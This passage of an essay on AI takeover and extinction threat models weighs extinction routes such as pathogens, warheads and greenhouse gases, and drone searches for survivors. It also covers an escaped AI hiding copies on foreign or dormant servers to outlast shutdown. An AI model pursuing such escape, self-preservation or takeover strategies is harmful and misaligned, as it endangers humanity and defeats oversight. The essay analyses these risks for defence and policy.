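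1. **Nuclear war.** Exploding all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors.
2. **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would spare more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.
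3. **Heating the planet.** A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Being dispersed would not help in that case.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep running without them.

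Dispersal is a good defence against a single attack but a weaker one against a long search. If an AI had a million drones that could each search ten square kilometres a day, they would cover all the world's land in about two weeks. They would not find everyone, since even whole roads in Laos escaped the Americans for years. But an AI could repeat the search as often as it liked, whereas the United States eventually lost patience.

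Vermeer's case for human resilience is therefore strongest in the early years of a conflict, when an AI still needs people and has few robots. It weakens if the AI can take control first and kill later. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) makes this objection, pointing out that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's population. An AI that controlled the survivors could take as long as it wanted to kill them.

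The Dutch figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender, but the true share was still tiny. Dutch people went on resisting after the surrender, and Allied armies with bases in Britain and factories in North America drove the Germans out by 1945. After a worldwide takeover, there would be no outside army to do that.

### Why a hiding place is not a base

Even if 800,000 people survived, they might be unable to fight. The communist forces in South Vietnam needed few supplies from outside, but most of those supplies were ammunition, much of it made in foreign factories. Survivors in scattered refuges would have to live on what they had stored or could grow, and could not replace a broken radio or a used missile.

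Hiding also conflicts with fighting, because a group that depends on secrecy has to avoid travel, radio traffic and large stores, all of which an army needs. PAVN could keep using base areas that the Americans had found and bombed, because it could repair and restock them. A hostile AI that found a base would have no obvious reason to limit its attack to bombing.

A submarine armed with nuclear missiles would be an exception for a short time, since it could hide and still threaten data centres, but it would have nowhere to reload.

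Refuges and stockpiles might be more useful before a takeover was complete. People could try to stop an AI by shutting down networks, factories or the power supply, though this would do them terrible harm. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they had already secured food, medicine and backup power. A believable threat to shut everything down might also deter an AI from trying to take over. Refuges and stockpiles would only have to keep people alive through the shutdown, but they would have to do so for whole populations instead of a few hundred survivors.

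### When the AI has the sanctuary

In the early stages, the AI might be the side with somewhere to hide. Copies could run on servers in a country whose government did not know about them, did not believe the warnings or found the AI useful. Officials in the scenario AI 2027 worry that an escaped AI might seek protection from a foreign adversary. Nobody is sure how to prevent this, so they settle for an emergency shutdown system in data centres, which could not shut down servers abroad.

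An AI could have both kinds of sanctuary at once. Its enemies might not find dormant copies spread across many devices, and might not dare to attack copies that another state was openly hosting. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping an AI that has spread across borders would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Coordination would depend partly on proving who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was behind it emerged as central to shaping the international response.

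A government that wanted to destroy servers in another country would have to weigh the risk of war, as Johnson did over North Vietnam. It would also have to find nearly every copy of the AI, because a surviving copy could start again once the networks came back on.
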